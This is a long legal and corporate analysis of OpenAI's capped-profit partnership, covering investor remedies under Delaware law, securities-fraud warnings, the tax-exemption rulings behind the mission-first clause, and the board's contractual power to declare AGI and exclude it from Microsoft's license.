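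But because the cap is a fixed sum, it is worth less the longer investors wait for it. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a $1 billion payment 20 years from now is worth about $149 million today. When OpenAI announced the partnership, it did not mention any increase in the cap to compensate investors for delay. By delaying payment, reinvestment could therefore take away much of an investor's gain even if OpenAI eventually paid the maximum.

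Even if the business never distributed a profit, holders might still make money by selling their interests. The Aestas agreement let the manager organize sales of vested interests to outside buyers and decide the price, the quantity and who could take part. A former employee told Obsolete that staff had "millions of dollars on the line" in one such sale when the board fired Altman in November 2023.

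An investor would have the clearest legal claim if OpenAI declared a distribution and then paid too little. Once a partner becomes entitled to a distribution, Delaware law normally gives that partner the remedies of a creditor. Similarly, under the Aestas agreement, departing employees who signed away their other claims kept their rights over required payments that Aestas had withheld through gross negligence or willful misconduct.

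At most once per fiscal year, former employees could also pay an accounting firm to check whether they had received everything they were owed. The firm could tell them only whether they had, without showing them the accounts. These provisions protected payments the agreement required, so they would not have helped someone who wanted Aestas to distribute more.

Reinvestment would be much harder to challenge. The notice allowed it without any obligation to the limited partners, and nobody could claim to have expected a yearly payment. An investor would probably have to show that the money went to something other than research, development or related expenses. That would be easy if the money bought a director a house, but salaries, data centers and safety testing would all plausibly count as permitted expenses.

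The sentence that permits reinvestment does not itself require the spending to serve the mission. The general partner could use the cash to develop a purely commercial product, and the sentence would still allow it as research and development. Investors would have little reason to object, but people who cared about the nonprofit's purpose might.

An investor could not challenge the cap just because OpenAI became more successful than expected. The cap was part of the deal from the start and was meant to capture excess profits. The investor could still dispute OpenAI's calculations, for example if OpenAI counted the proceeds of a private sale toward the cap when the agreement did not allow it.

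### What the clause took from the Charter

The notice protected a duty to the mission and to "the principles advanced in" the Charter, which arguably brought several of the Charter's commitments into the contract. In the Charter, OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for the benefit of all and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". It also promised to do the research needed to make AGI safe and to act to minimize conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders.

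*An Open Letter*, published by Not For Private Gain in 2025, treats the Charter as placing OpenAI's financial and competitive goals below its charitable purpose. The clearest example is OpenAI's promise that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" rival gets near AGI first, OpenAI will drop out of the race and assist it. The letter lists this commitment among six safeguards in OpenAI's existing structure.

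If OpenAI kept the promise, it might have to give up its products just as they became extremely valuable and put its staff to work for a rival. The $10 million investor could lose everything even if no one had managed the business badly. But OpenAI had made this risk clear by naming the Charter in the notice and by warning in 2019 that a merger could leave investors with nothing. A claim based on the implied covenant would probably fail because investors could not argue that no one had considered the possibility.

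A merger, which OpenAI mentioned in the announcement but not in the Charter, could give investors more power. Under Delaware's default rule, a limited partnership can merge only if the general partner and limited partners who hold more than half of the interests in its profits approve. A partnership agreement can change this rule, and OpenAI's may have. Canceling a product and lending researchers to another laboratory would not normally require a vote.

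Forcing OpenAI to keep the promise would be much harder than defending a decision to keep it. The Charter has no test for whether a project is value-aligned or safety-conscious. Its example of when OpenAI would act is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years," but this is only what a typical condition "might be." Two experts could put the same rival's chances at 40 and 60 percent, and they would also need to agree on what counts as AGI.

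OpenAI left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements", so keeping the promise also required a deal with another organization. A judge could not easily write that deal or force a rival to accept help. Delaware courts sometimes enforce a promise to negotiate in good faith, but the rival would not be a party to OpenAI's operating agreement. Whoever sued would also need the right to enforce that agreement.

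The nonprofit also controlled the Charter's text, and the notice does not specify the 2018 version. If the nonprofit had revised the stop-and-assist promise, the parties could have disagreed about whether the old or new wording applied to their contract.

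## What the warnings did under securities and tax law

While Delaware law governed what OpenAI's managers owed existing investors, federal securities law governed what OpenAI could tell investors before they paid. An investor who has read that a business may never make a profit will struggle to show that its managers tricked them into expecting one. The mission-first clause also mattered to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), because the nonprofit could have lost its tax exemption by running a business mainly for the benefit of private investors.

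### Whether the interests were securities

In *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* (1946), the Supreme Court held that an arrangement is a security if people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. Limited partnership interests usually qualify because limited partners depend on the general partner to run the business.

A judge would almost certainly have treated the interests held by OpenAI's investors as securities. OpenAI offered its first investors up to 100 times their money, and the cover page of the Aestas agreement describes its interests as unregistered under the Securities Act. Taken literally, the donation line could support an argument that the investors expected no profit and therefore held no securities. That argument has some precedent in *United Housing Foundation v. Forman* (1975), where the Supreme Court decided that shares in a New York housing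 cooperative were not securities because people bought them to get apartments.

A company that sells securities privately can avoid registering them, but it is still liable for fraud. In *Barrios v. Paco Pharmaceutical Services* (1993), a New York federal case, 577 people had invested $25 million in a partnership that financed pharmaceutical research. They bought their interests through a confidential memorandum, much as OpenAI's investors relied on private paperwork. Later, 73 of them sued.

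### When a warning defeats a fraud claim

Investors who sue for fraud usually do so under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5. They must show that the seller knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. They must also show that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it.

A clear warning can defeat such a claim under a doctrine called "bespeaks caution". If a seller explains the specific risks of a forecast when making it, a judge may decide that the forecast could not have misled a reasonable investor. According to FindLaw's *Application Of The Safe Harbor For Forward-Looking Statements*, almost all federal appeals courts have adopted some version of the doctrine. Some hold that the warning makes the forecast immaterial, while others hold that it makes relying on the forecast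 unreasonable. In either case, a judge can often end the lawsuit before trial.

The leading case is *In re Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation* (1993). Investors had bought bonds to finance the Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. The prospectus stated a belief that the casino would earn enough to pay its debts, but also explained in detail why it might not. The Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of the investors' claims. However, the court required warnings to address the particular forecast and said that a general statement that an investment is risky would ordinarily not be enough.

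Courts have applied the doctrine to private offerings too. In *Saltzberg v. TM Sterling/Austin Associates* (1995), the Eleventh Circuit ruled for the sellers because their memorandum repeated specific warnings and tied them to the projections the investors complained about. In the Second Circuit's *Halperin v. eBanker USA.com* (2002), investors complained about statements on whether the company would register its shares for public trading, but the company had written that there was no assurance it would. *Judicial Interpretations*, a chapter on securities law, quotes the judge, who wrote that the warnings did not just bespeak caution but "shout it from the rooftops".

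By this standard, some parts of OpenAI's notice offered more protection than others. The line calling the investment high-risk is close to the general warnings that the Third Circuit considered inadequate. The statements that OpenAI might never make a profit, had no obligation to try and could reinvest all its cash are much more specific. Suppose an OpenAI executive had told an investor in 2019 that the partnership would probably pay out 20 times the investment within ten years. If the payout never came, these statements would have given OpenAI a strong defense.

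### What a warning cannot excuse

Warning investors about future risks does not excuse lying to them about existing facts. If the same executive had falsely claimed that a customer had already signed a $500 million contract, the notice would have done little to protect OpenAI, because an investor could accept every risk in it and still be deceived about the contract.

In *EP MedSystems v. EchoCath* (2000), EP MedSystems alleged that EchoCath's chief executive persuaded it to invest $1.4 million by saying that EchoCath had negotiated at length with four prominent companies and that contracts were "imminent". The trial judge dismissed the case because EchoCath's public filings contained cautionary language. The Third Circuit revived it because those general warnings did not address the chief executive's statements about the negotiations.

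A warning can mislead investors if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. *Recent Cases Clarify When Risk Disclosures Trigger Liability*, an article by the law firm Katten, quotes a 2024 decision that calls rulings in favor of claims based on such warnings "relatively uncommon". But if OpenAI had already decided never to pay its investors, a warning that it "may never make a profit" would not have disclosed that decision.

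Section 29(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 voids any provision that binds a person to waive compliance with the Act. OpenAI therefore could not have made investors give up their right to sue under the Act, and the reinvestment clause in the notice could not have released OpenAI from its duty not to defraud them.

Some sellers instead ask buyers to confirm that they did not rely on anything outside the written contract. Courts disagree about how far this protects the seller. In *Harsco v. Segui* (1996), the Second Circuit enforced such a clause between sophisticated companies that had negotiated it. In *AES v. Dow Chemical* (2003), the Third Circuit held that section 29(a) prevented a similar clause from automatically defeating a fraud claim, though the clause was still evidence that the buyer's reliance was unreasonable. OpenAI's notice would at most have been such evidence, because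 investors promised nothing in it.

The release that departing Aestas members had to sign is a harder case. Section 29(a) mainly targets waivers signed in advance, and courts often enforce releases of claims that have already arisen. But those releases usually come from negotiated settlements. A former employee who had to sign or lose their units could argue that their release was different, particularly if they did not know about the fraud when they signed.

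Congress created a separate safe harbor for forecasts in 1995, but it did not cover OpenAI's private fundraising. It protects only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC and excludes offerings by partnerships and limited liability companies, so OpenAI LP fell outside it on both grounds. OpenAI therefore had to rely on the bespeaks caution doctrine, which gives less protection than the safe harbor. Some courts read the safe harbor to protect a forecast with adequate warnings even if the speaker knew it was false.

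### Why the investments were not donations

Investors had the same rights whether or not they followed the advice to view their investment as a donation. If OpenAI LP had owed an investor a distribution, it could not have kept the money by calling the original payment a gift.

Tax law also doesn't treat a payment as a gift just because it is called one. In *Commissioner v. Duberstein* (1960), the Supreme Court described a gift as coming from "detached and disinterested generosity". In *United States v. American Bar Endowment* (1986), it held that people who receive something in return for a payment to a charity can deduct only the amount they paid above its value, and only if they intended that excess as a gift. OpenAI's investors received a financial interest in return for their money, and they paid it to a for-profit partnership. US taxpayers can deduct contributions only if they go to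 charities or certain other qualifying organizations.

Consider someone who gives $10 million to the OpenAI nonprofit. They can usually deduct the gift, within limits, and will never get the money back. If they instead invest the $10 million in OpenAI LP, they get no charitable deduction. If they later sell the interest for $50 million, they owe tax on a gain of about $40 million, and if it becomes worthless, they can usually claim a loss. (This leaves out the yearly profits and losses that a partnership passes on to its partners.)

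OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 reports contributions to the nonprofit of about $33.6 million in 2019 and $2.7 million in 2020. These totals are far too small to include Microsoft's $1 billion investment, which the nonprofit did not count as a contribution.

A private foundation can make a "program-related investment", which is close in spirit to a donation because it must primarily serve a charitable purpose and cannot have making money as a significant purpose. Reid Hoffman's foundation might have treated its stake this way, but OpenAI did not discuss the investors' tax treatment in its announcement. Even a program-related investment gives the foundation an asset that can pay it back.

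Public Citizen (2024), a consumer advocacy group, wrote to California's attorney general that OpenAI's investors "are literally warned to treat their investments as if they were donations". It argued that removing the mission-first restriction could dramatically increase the company's value, so the nonprofit should receive more for giving up control. This argument works only if investors already owned something valuable and the restriction lowered its price. Public Citizen also noted that an employee share sale had valued the company at $86 billion, a price buyers would not have paid if they had simply wanted to donate.

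### Why a charity needed the mission-first clause

A US charity must operate for exempt purposes, such as education or science, and can give private parties only incidental benefits. Partnerships with investors are therefore risky, because if the charity is the general partner and has to maximize the limited partners' profits, the IRS can argue that the charity now operates for their benefit.

The courts began to accept such partnerships in *Plumstead Theatre Society v. Commissioner* (1980). A nonprofit theater company had sold a limited partnership part of its rights in a play to raise money for the production. The Tax Court upheld the company's exemption, partly because the investors had no control over the company and the company did not have to repay them from its own funds.

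The mission-first clause most resembles a provision described in a later IRS ruling on hospitals, *Rev. Rul. 98-15* (1998). A revenue ruling is an official statement of how tax law applies to a given set of facts. In the arrangement the IRS approved, the hospital company's governing documents stated that the board's duty to serve the community overrode any duty to benefit the owners financially. OpenAI's clause has the same structure, but its mission is AGI for humanity instead of health care for the community.

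Control became the central question in *St. David's Health Care System v. United States* (2003). St. David's, a Texas nonprofit, had put all its hospital assets into a partnership with a for-profit hospital chain. In a passage quoted by Aprill and colleagues, the Fifth Circuit wrote that if a nonprofit enters a partnership and "retains control", the court will presume that its activities there primarily further its exempt purpose, and will presume the opposite if the nonprofit gives up control. The evidence on whether St. David's had kept control was mixed, so the Fifth Circuit sent the case back for trial, and a jury later sided with the hospital.

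The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 2004-51* (2004) deals with a smaller venture. A university and a for-profit company each owned half of an LLC that offered video training seminars to teachers, and each chose three of its six directors. The university kept its tax exemption because it alone approved the curriculum, materials, instructors and standards for completing the course. Mondaq's *Court Decision and IRS Revenue Ruling Provide Additional Support* notes that this was the first time the IRS had explicitly accepted such a venture when the exempt organization lacked majority voting control.

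The university's contract also barred the LLC from doing anything that would endanger the university's exemption. CAPLAW (2004), a legal organization for community action agencies, noted that the LLC had to make contracts at fair market value and pay its owners in proportion to their stakes. OpenAI's caps did not meet this last condition because investors and the nonprofit would not share returns proportionally. However, the nonprofit would receive everything above the caps, so at very high profits the disproportion would favor the nonprofit.

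### What OpenAI told the IRS about its agreement

Form 990, the annual return that charities file with the IRS, includes a question about whether they have a written policy for joint ventures. In its returns for 2020 and 2021, OpenAI said that it had no such policy for OpenAI LP but had taken "extensive steps to safeguard its exempt status", of which it listed four.

| Safeguard OpenAI reported | Similar condition in earlier cases or rulings |
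|---|---|
| The nonprofit controlled the partnership through its general partner | Control in *St. David's* |
| The partnership agreement put exempt purposes ahead of maximizing other participants' profits | The overriding duty in *Rev. Rul. 98-15* |
| The partnership could not engage in activities that would jeopardize the exemption | The same restriction in *Rev. Rul. 2004-51* |
| Contracts with the nonprofit had to be at arm's length or on terms more favorable to it | Fair-market contracts in *Rev. Rul. 2004-51* |

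OpenAI's list closely follows the examples in the IRS's instructions for the form, including the phrase "more favorable to the organization". That phrase may therefore not have come from the agreement. The list is good evidence that the agreement had terms of these four kinds, but poor evidence of their wording.

A version of OpenAI's 2020 tax return filed in California states that the nonprofit gave the partnership a license in exchange for an interest of equal value. OpenAI says an independent appraiser valued the license and a majority of the nonprofit's independent directors approved the deal. The valuation matters because a charity that sells its technology too cheaply to a business with private investors may be giving those investors an improper benefit.

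The 2020 return also shows routine dealings between the nonprofit and OpenAI LP. The nonprofit shared about $3.2 million of facilities and other assets and $0.7 million of staff costs with the partnership, which reimbursed it in full. The nonprofit also sold the partnership $208,690 of assets. OpenAI reported all these amounts at fair market value.

OpenAI later used the investor warning to defend its record as a charity. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its lawyers quoted the mission-first clause and the right to reinvest cash as consistent with the nonprofit's charitable mission. That passage omitted the donation line, which would have sounded more charitable than the terms they quoted.

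### Why OpenAI followed guidance that did not strictly apply

Aprill and colleagues argue that OpenAI echoed *Rev. Rul. 2004-51* even though it did not have to. The ruling concerns an LLC that the IRS treats as a partnership, whereas OpenAI LP was a limited partnership run by its general partner, and its LLC subsidiary had chosen to be taxed as a corporation. The subsidiary's choice helped keep its business income from reaching the nonprofit as unrelated business taxable income.

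The reasoning about the subsidiary probably mixes up two companies. Aprill and colleagues apply it to the LLC in which Microsoft invested, OpenAI Global, but they cite the nonprofit's 2021 tax return. OpenAI did not form OpenAI Global until December 2022, so that return cannot show how OpenAI Global was taxed. The 2020 return lists an older company, OpenAI LLC, as a corporation for tax purposes, so the 2021 return probably refers to that company too.

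A stronger reason the university ruling was a poor match is that the video seminars were an insubstantial part of the university's work, whereas OpenAI LP carried out most of OpenAI's research. The nonprofit had 11 employees in 2020, and on its tax return it attributed GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released that year, to its control of the partnership. In this respect OpenAI looked more like St. David's, which had put its whole hospital business into a partnership.

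No ruling covered a charity that controlled a partnership with capped investors, so OpenAI's safest option was to combine the protections from the closest examples. Aprill and colleagues compare this to wearing both a belt and suspenders. OpenAI probably gave up little by doing so, since the founders already wanted the nonprofit to stay in control. The tax conditions gave them another reason to write that control into the agreement.

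None of these conditions required OpenAI to mention AGI, name the Charter or compare investments to donations. According to Aprill and colleagues, the IRS checks that a charity pursues a valid exempt purpose, but it generally doesn't matter which one. They add that a charity can report a change of purpose on Form 990. In its return for 2023, OpenAI (2024) still described its mission as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It has since dropped that commitment from its mission statement, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*.

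## The board's power to decide that AGI had been reached

Tax law gave OpenAI a reason to keep the nonprofit's board in control. In a June 2023 description of its structure, OpenAI also wrote that "the board determines when we've attained AGI". The same passage, quoted by Fortune (2024), described such a system as "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". IP is intellectual property, such as the rights to OpenAI's models and code. A vote by a few directors of a charity could therefore keep OpenAI's most advanced technology from Microsoft, which had paid for much of its development.

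### Where the power came from

The board controlled the general partner, and through it the business, so it could decide on OpenAI's behalf, without special permission, whether a system was AGI. But a company's opinion does not normally change what it owes others under a contract. The board's decision could limit Microsoft's rights only if Microsoft had agreed to let it do so.

That agreement is most likely in the 36-page contract the two companies signed in 2019. Lawyers rarely define a term they don't use elsewhere in a contract, so the definition of AGI is good evidence that some right or duty depended on it. It is weaker evidence that the board had the power to decide when AGI had been reached, because a contract can define AGI and still leave that decision to a judge, an arbitrator or both companies together. The Verge reported the definition but not who applied it, by what procedure,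 whether Microsoft could dispute the result or which state's law governed the contract.

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the public wording to OpenAI's announcement of the deal on July 22, 2019, which said that OpenAI intended to "license some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* describes a "hidden clause", exposed by press reports in July 2025, that gave the board "sole authority" to declare AGI. The clause's text may have been private, but OpenAI had publicly limited the license to pre-AGI technology six years earlier and had named the board as the decision-maker by 2023.

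There is little sign of this power in what is known of the partnership agreement. GeekWire describes an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 on the "Major Decisions" that needed limited partners' approval, including changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. GeekWire does not list an AGI decision among them. The Verge's summary of the 2018 term sheet does not include one either, and the public versions of the investor notice mention AGI only as part of the mission or when discussing the future of money. Most of the agreement is private, so it could still contain such a term.

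When the companies amended their deal in October 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that an independent panel would "now" verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. This suggests that OpenAI's declaration would previously have taken effect without an outside check. But the companies could have added or changed the board's role when they agreed on new investments in 2021 and 2023.

The exclusion of AGI from Microsoft's license dates from 2019. By June 2023, OpenAI was telling the public that its board would decide when AGI had been reached, and Microsoft had probably agreed to this by contract. The evidence does not show that the 2019 contract itself named the board as the decision-maker.

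### Why Microsoft accepted the limit

The Information, a technology news site, reported that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the provision in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. Internal Microsoft emails reviewed by GeekWire are consistent with this account. In January 2018, when executives were debating whether to expand their work with OpenAI, Microsoft's head of AI research, Harry Shum, wrote that he had visited the lab the year before and seen no sign that AGI was close.

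Microsoft also had reasons to invest that did not depend on owning AGI. In June 2019, chief technology officer Kevin Scott and chief financial officer Amy Hood asked Microsoft's board to approve the first $1 billion. According to GeekWire, Scott warned in their memo that Google had pulled ahead and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" Google's results. He wanted a customer whose work would show Microsoft what its Azure cloud service needed. Hood wrote in July that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from Azure than from the capped return on its investment. Pre-AGI models and a large cloud customer would have provided both benefits, so Microsoft probably thought it gave up little by accepting the AGI exclusion.

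In public, the companies presented AGI as a shared goal. Microsoft (2019) announced a vision of AGI working with people on climate change, health care and education. Microsoft was helping to pay for the development of AGI, but its license would not cover AGI.

Microsoft had more to lose from the concession as the partnership grew. At the 2026 trial, Microsoft executive Michael Wetter testified that the company's total spending related to OpenAI was "upwards of $100 billion", including investments, Azure infrastructure and hosting. Microsoft had also built Copilot, its AI assistant, on OpenAI's models.

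### What would stay in the license

Before the board could decide whether a system was AGI, OpenAI's staff would have to test it and report their findings to the directors, who would then vote. OpenAI wrote that Microsoft's terms "only apply to pre-AGI technology", so if the directors decided that the system was AGI, Microsoft's license would not cover it, but Microsoft would keep its rights to earlier technology.

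OpenAI did not explain how the directors would get their information, and its record of informing them gives some reason for concern. According to GeekWire, two directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, learned that OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 when they saw screenshots on social media. Toner testified that she was "used to the board not being very informed". Altman said the board had discussed a chat product for months, but acknowledged that he had probably not emailed the board about the release. A board could easily miss that AGI had been reached if the staff who tested new models did not report the results.

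The meaning of "pre-AGI" is also unclear. Suppose OpenAI releases Model A and Microsoft builds it into its office software. A year later, the board decides that Model B is AGI. OpenAI then uses Model B to train Model C, a small, cheap model that cannot do most human work. "Pre-AGI" could include Model C because it is less capable than AGI, or exclude it because it was made after AGI.

| Hypothetical technology | If "pre-AGI" refers to time | If "pre-AGI" refers to ability |
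|---|---|---|
| Model A, released a year before the vote | Licensed | Licensed |
| Model B, the system the board calls AGI | Not licensed | Not licensed |
| Model C, a weaker model released after the vote | Not licensed | Licensed |
| An update to Model A released after the vote, still short of AGI | Not licensed | Licensed |

OpenAI's description fits the reading based on ability slightly better, because it excludes "such a system" rather than everything OpenAI makes afterward. Another line from its website, which the newsletter enlightenedspectator quotes, similarly describes AGI as "explicitly carved out of all commercial and IP licensing agreements". But GeekWire wrote that the clause could have cut Microsoft off from future models, which fits the reading based on time.

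Willison goes further, writing that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become "null and void", which would mean Microsoft lost Model A too. OpenAI's own wording does not support this, but keeping Model A might not have helped Microsoft much. Customers usually want the newest model, so a permanent right to Model A would be worth little once a competitor could offer Model B.

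Timing could cause another dispute. Suppose Microsoft starts selling a new model in June and the board decides in December that the model is AGI. Microsoft's sales before December were legitimate if the exclusion depends on the board's vote, but not if it depends on what the model can do. A carefully drafted contract would set a notice period and a date on which the rights end.

### How directors could disagree about the definition

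Directors could interpret several words in the definition differently. For example, they might disagree about whether it covers a hypothetical system that can do many office jobs and works alone for three days at a time before a person checks the results, but can't reliably control a robot.

Suppose also that workers across the economy earn $10 trillion a year in wages, $6 trillion for work done on computers and $4 trillion for physical or face-to-face work. The system does better than a typical trained worker on computer work worth $4.8 trillion, but better than leading professionals on only $2.4 trillion of that work.

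Directors could disagree about whether a system is "highly autonomous." One could argue that a system that works for three days without help qualifies, since many employees see their managers more often than that. Another could reply that a system is not autonomous if someone has to check everything it produces. They might also disagree about whether the checks show a weakness in the system, since it may be able to work alone if OpenAI requires them only as a precaution.

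To decide whether a system "outperforms humans," a director must choose which humans to compare it with. A typical accountant is easier to outperform than the best accountant at a large firm. The director must also decide how much cost and speed matter. Most employers might say a system outperforms a person if it writes slightly worse reports but finishes each one in a minute for ten cents.

**"Most"** normally means more than half, but it is unclear what should be counted. The example uses wages. A director could instead count workers, hours, occupations or individual tasks, and get a different answer. Counting workers would give more weight to low-paid physical jobs and probably make the system look less impressive.

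The phrase "economically valuable work" in the definition is not limited to computer work, so its ordinary meaning includes nursing, cooking and construction. A director who thought of AGI as a form of intelligence might still exclude mainly manual work. Another could include unpaid work that has economic value, such as caring for a child at home.

These choices decide whether the hypothetical system is AGI, even if the directors agree on every test result.

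| Director's method | Work on which the system does better | Share | Is it AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical worker, computer work only | $4.8 trillion of $6 trillion | 80% | Yes |
| Leading professional, computer work only | $2.4 trillion of $6 trillion | 40% | No |
| Typical worker, all paid work | $4.8 trillion of $10 trillion | 48% | No |
| Typical worker, all paid work, after an upgrade for warehouse robots | $5.3 trillion of $10 trillion | 53% | Yes |

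The last row assumes an upgrade that lets the system do another $0.5 trillion of physical work. Under that method, a modest improvement in moving boxes would qualify the system as AGI and exclude it from Microsoft's license.

Wages also change as AI improves. If a system translates documents almost for free, businesses will pay people much less to translate them, and translation will make up a smaller share of total wages. A director who used current wages could then give the system a lower score because it translates well. Using wages from 2019, when the companies signed the contract, would avoid this problem but would ignore kinds of work that have appeared since.

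The contract refers to "a" system, whereas the Charter refers to "systems". Suppose OpenAI had six specialized models, each outperforming people at a different 10 percent of all work. Together they would cover 60 percent and might satisfy the Charter. They would not satisfy the contract unless OpenAI combined them in one product and the board treated that product as the system.

OpenAI's July 2019 post on the Microsoft deal would add to the confusion because it described AGI as a system that could master a field "to the world-expert level" and master more fields than any one human. A system with expert knowledge of 30 sciences would meet that description but might do far less than half of all paid work. A judge would start with the definition in the contract and might consider the 2019 post only if the contract's words were ambiguous.

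Willison argues that if a contract depends on knowing when AGI has arrived, it needs "something a little more concrete" than the Charter's definition. The companies seem to have reached the same conclusion, since they reportedly added a profit threshold in 2023.

### Reasons to declare AGI and reasons to wait

Fortune wrote that reaching AGI would change everything "to OpenAI's advantage". OpenAI could license the new system to Microsoft's competitors, keep it for its own products or charge Microsoft a new price for it. The possibility of a board vote could also help OpenAI, because Microsoft might accept worse terms elsewhere in the partnership to avoid one.

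OpenAI's mission could also give the charity's board good reason to prevent one company from holding broad commercial rights to AGI, since AGI was supposed to benefit all of humanity. Musk raised this concern in May 2023, when he arranged for his lawyer to review documents about OpenAI's structure. He wrote in a message, now a trial exhibit, that he worried Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI".

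But OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for money and computing power. Mira Murati, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote in her notes that the company's most-cited goal in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that OpenAI needed that revenue to justify Microsoft's next investment, which could be as much as $10 billion. If the board had declared AGI that year, it would have denied Microsoft the technology it most wanted while OpenAI was seeking that investment.

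This gave OpenAI a reason to interpret AGI strictly while it needed Microsoft and more loosely when it didn't. The definition left so much room for judgment that neither interpretation would require anyone to lie. Fortune suggested that OpenAI might reveal little and then suddenly announce AGI, even though the company had by then described progress toward AGI as a series of five levels.

OpenAI excluded AGI from Microsoft's licenses and commercial terms but did not cancel its investment, so Microsoft could still receive a share of the profits from AGI, up to its cap. However, Hood expected most of the money to come from Azure, so Microsoft would probably have lost more as a customer and cloud provider than it gained as an investor.

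OpenAI barred directors with a financial stake in the partnership from voting on matters where the mission and the limited partners' interests conflicted. The rule probably covered a decision that AGI had been reached, because Microsoft, the largest limited partner, stood to lose part of its license. Some directors might therefore have had to stay out of the vote. Altman told Musk in October 2022 that he had never held equity in OpenAI, so the rule might not have excluded him, although he was responsible for raising money from Microsoft.

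The rule, as OpenAI described it, also did not cover ties to Microsoft. Reid Hoffman sat on the boards of both Microsoft and the OpenAI nonprofit when the companies made their 2019 deal. If the nonprofit's board had needed to decide then whether AGI had been reached, he would have owed loyalty both to a charity that might want to end the license and to a company that wanted to keep it. Directors in that position normally disclose the conflict and don't vote. Hoffman had left the nonprofit's board by November 2023.

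### How closely a court would examine the decision

If OpenAI's board had declared AGI, Microsoft could have sued and asked a judge to rule that its license still covered the system. The judge's role would have depended on how the contract assigned the decision about whether AGI had been reached.

If the contract only defined AGI, the judge would have to decide whether the system met the definition. Both companies would call experts, and the board's vote would be just one piece of evidence. The judge would face the same choices as the directors about wages, occupations and human experts.

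If the contract left the decision to the board, the judge would normally ask only whether the directors honestly decided that the system was AGI. Most American states require a party to use such contractual discretion in good faith, much as Delaware's implied covenant does for partnerships. As with reinvestment, the contract's exact standard would affect how closely the judge looked at the board's reasoning.

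The hypothetical office system shows how hard it would be for Microsoft to win under a good-faith standard. Suppose the directors hired independent economists, chose to count only computer work and concluded that the system had passed with 80 percent. Microsoft could argue that the correct figure was 48 percent, but a judge could think the board had chosen the wrong method and still find that it had acted honestly. In *Boardwalk*, expert advice protected the general partner because the agreement provided for that protection. Even without such a term, independent expert advice would help the directors show that they had taken the question seriously.

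Microsoft would have a better case if the directors' messages showed that they didn't believe the system was AGI, if they had voted without any tests, or if OpenAI had recently told investors that AGI was years away. Based on *Dieckman*, Microsoft could also argue that OpenAI could not rely on a vote it had obtained through deception or from conflicted directors.

The benefit to OpenAI would not by itself prove bad faith. Companies can generally use their contractual rights to their own advantage, and Microsoft had agreed to a limit that would obviously benefit OpenAI. A large and immediate gain could still make a judge more suspicious of a rushed or poorly explained vote.

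The slow pace of litigation would also have favored OpenAI. Musk's federal lawsuit, filed in 2024, did not reach a jury until late April 2026, and an AI model can become outdated in much less time. Microsoft could have asked for an order preserving its access during the case, but it would have had to show early on that it was likely to win. Without such an order, it might eventually have received only money.

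In 2023, the financial columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI's board building a benevolent superintelligence, paying investors their capped return and saying "bye". In the passage Willison quotes, the investors complain but have "no legal recourse" because they had agreed to the terms. Levine's account is roughly right for an investor who had received the maximum payment. It is less certain for Microsoft as a license holder, which could at least have argued that the board had not honestly decided that AGI had been reached.

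A refusal to declare AGI would be harder to challenge in court. Microsoft would have no reason to complain, and OpenAI's statement that the board "determines when" AGI has arrived does not set a deadline or require regular reviews. The directors could keep the license in place by never holding a vote. Musk tried to force a decision by asking a court to declare that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was AGI.

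### The 2023 criticism of the six directors

OpenAI's statement about the board drew wider attention shortly before the board fired Altman in November 2023. The six directors were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. VentureBeat, a technology news site, pointed out that there was little agreement on how to define AGI, and asked what it would mean for half a dozen people to decide whether AGI had arrived for OpenAI, "and therefore, the world".

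A vote by OpenAI's board that AGI had been reached could change Microsoft's rights, but it could not legally bind governments, scientists or other AI companies. The vote could still have a large practical effect, because a declaration from the maker of ChatGPT would attract wide attention and determine who could sell the system.

Gizmodo objected that defining intelligence was a philosophical question and that most of the directors OpenAI had chosen to answer it came from business. This criticism applies better to AGI in general than to OpenAI's definition, which concerns economic performance. Business experience would help a director judge whether companies could replace workers with a system. But Gizmodo was right that the board had a narrow range of experience, and its members would have needed to compare the system with nurses, electricians and teachers as well as programmers.

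OpenAI had an answer to the criticism in its description of the structure, which called the for-profit arm "legally bound to pursue the Nonprofit's mission". The directors' duty was to the charity's purpose rather than to Microsoft or other investors. On this view, the structure was meant to have a mission-bound board make the decision. Microsoft, if given the decision, could have kept its license by denying that AGI had been reached, and shareholders would also have had money at stake.

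The idea also fits the founders' earlier arguments about control. In 2015 Altman proposed that five people govern the new laboratory and decide how to use its technology "for the good of the world" when the answer wasn't obvious. Musk agreed. In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever objected to one person controlling AGI for similar reasons.

Musk wanted a larger group at that point, proposing a board of 12, or more likely 16 "if this board really ends up deciding the fate of the world". He also wanted every member to understand technology deeply and know at least the basics of AI. A board of that size could have included more kinds of expertise, but it would not have made the definition of AGI clearer.

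OpenAI's answer depended on directors who could act against Microsoft's wishes. On November 17, 2023, the board fired Altman without consulting Microsoft. Murati warned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman found out. The firing showed that the directors were willing to make a decision that could hurt OpenAI's largest investor.

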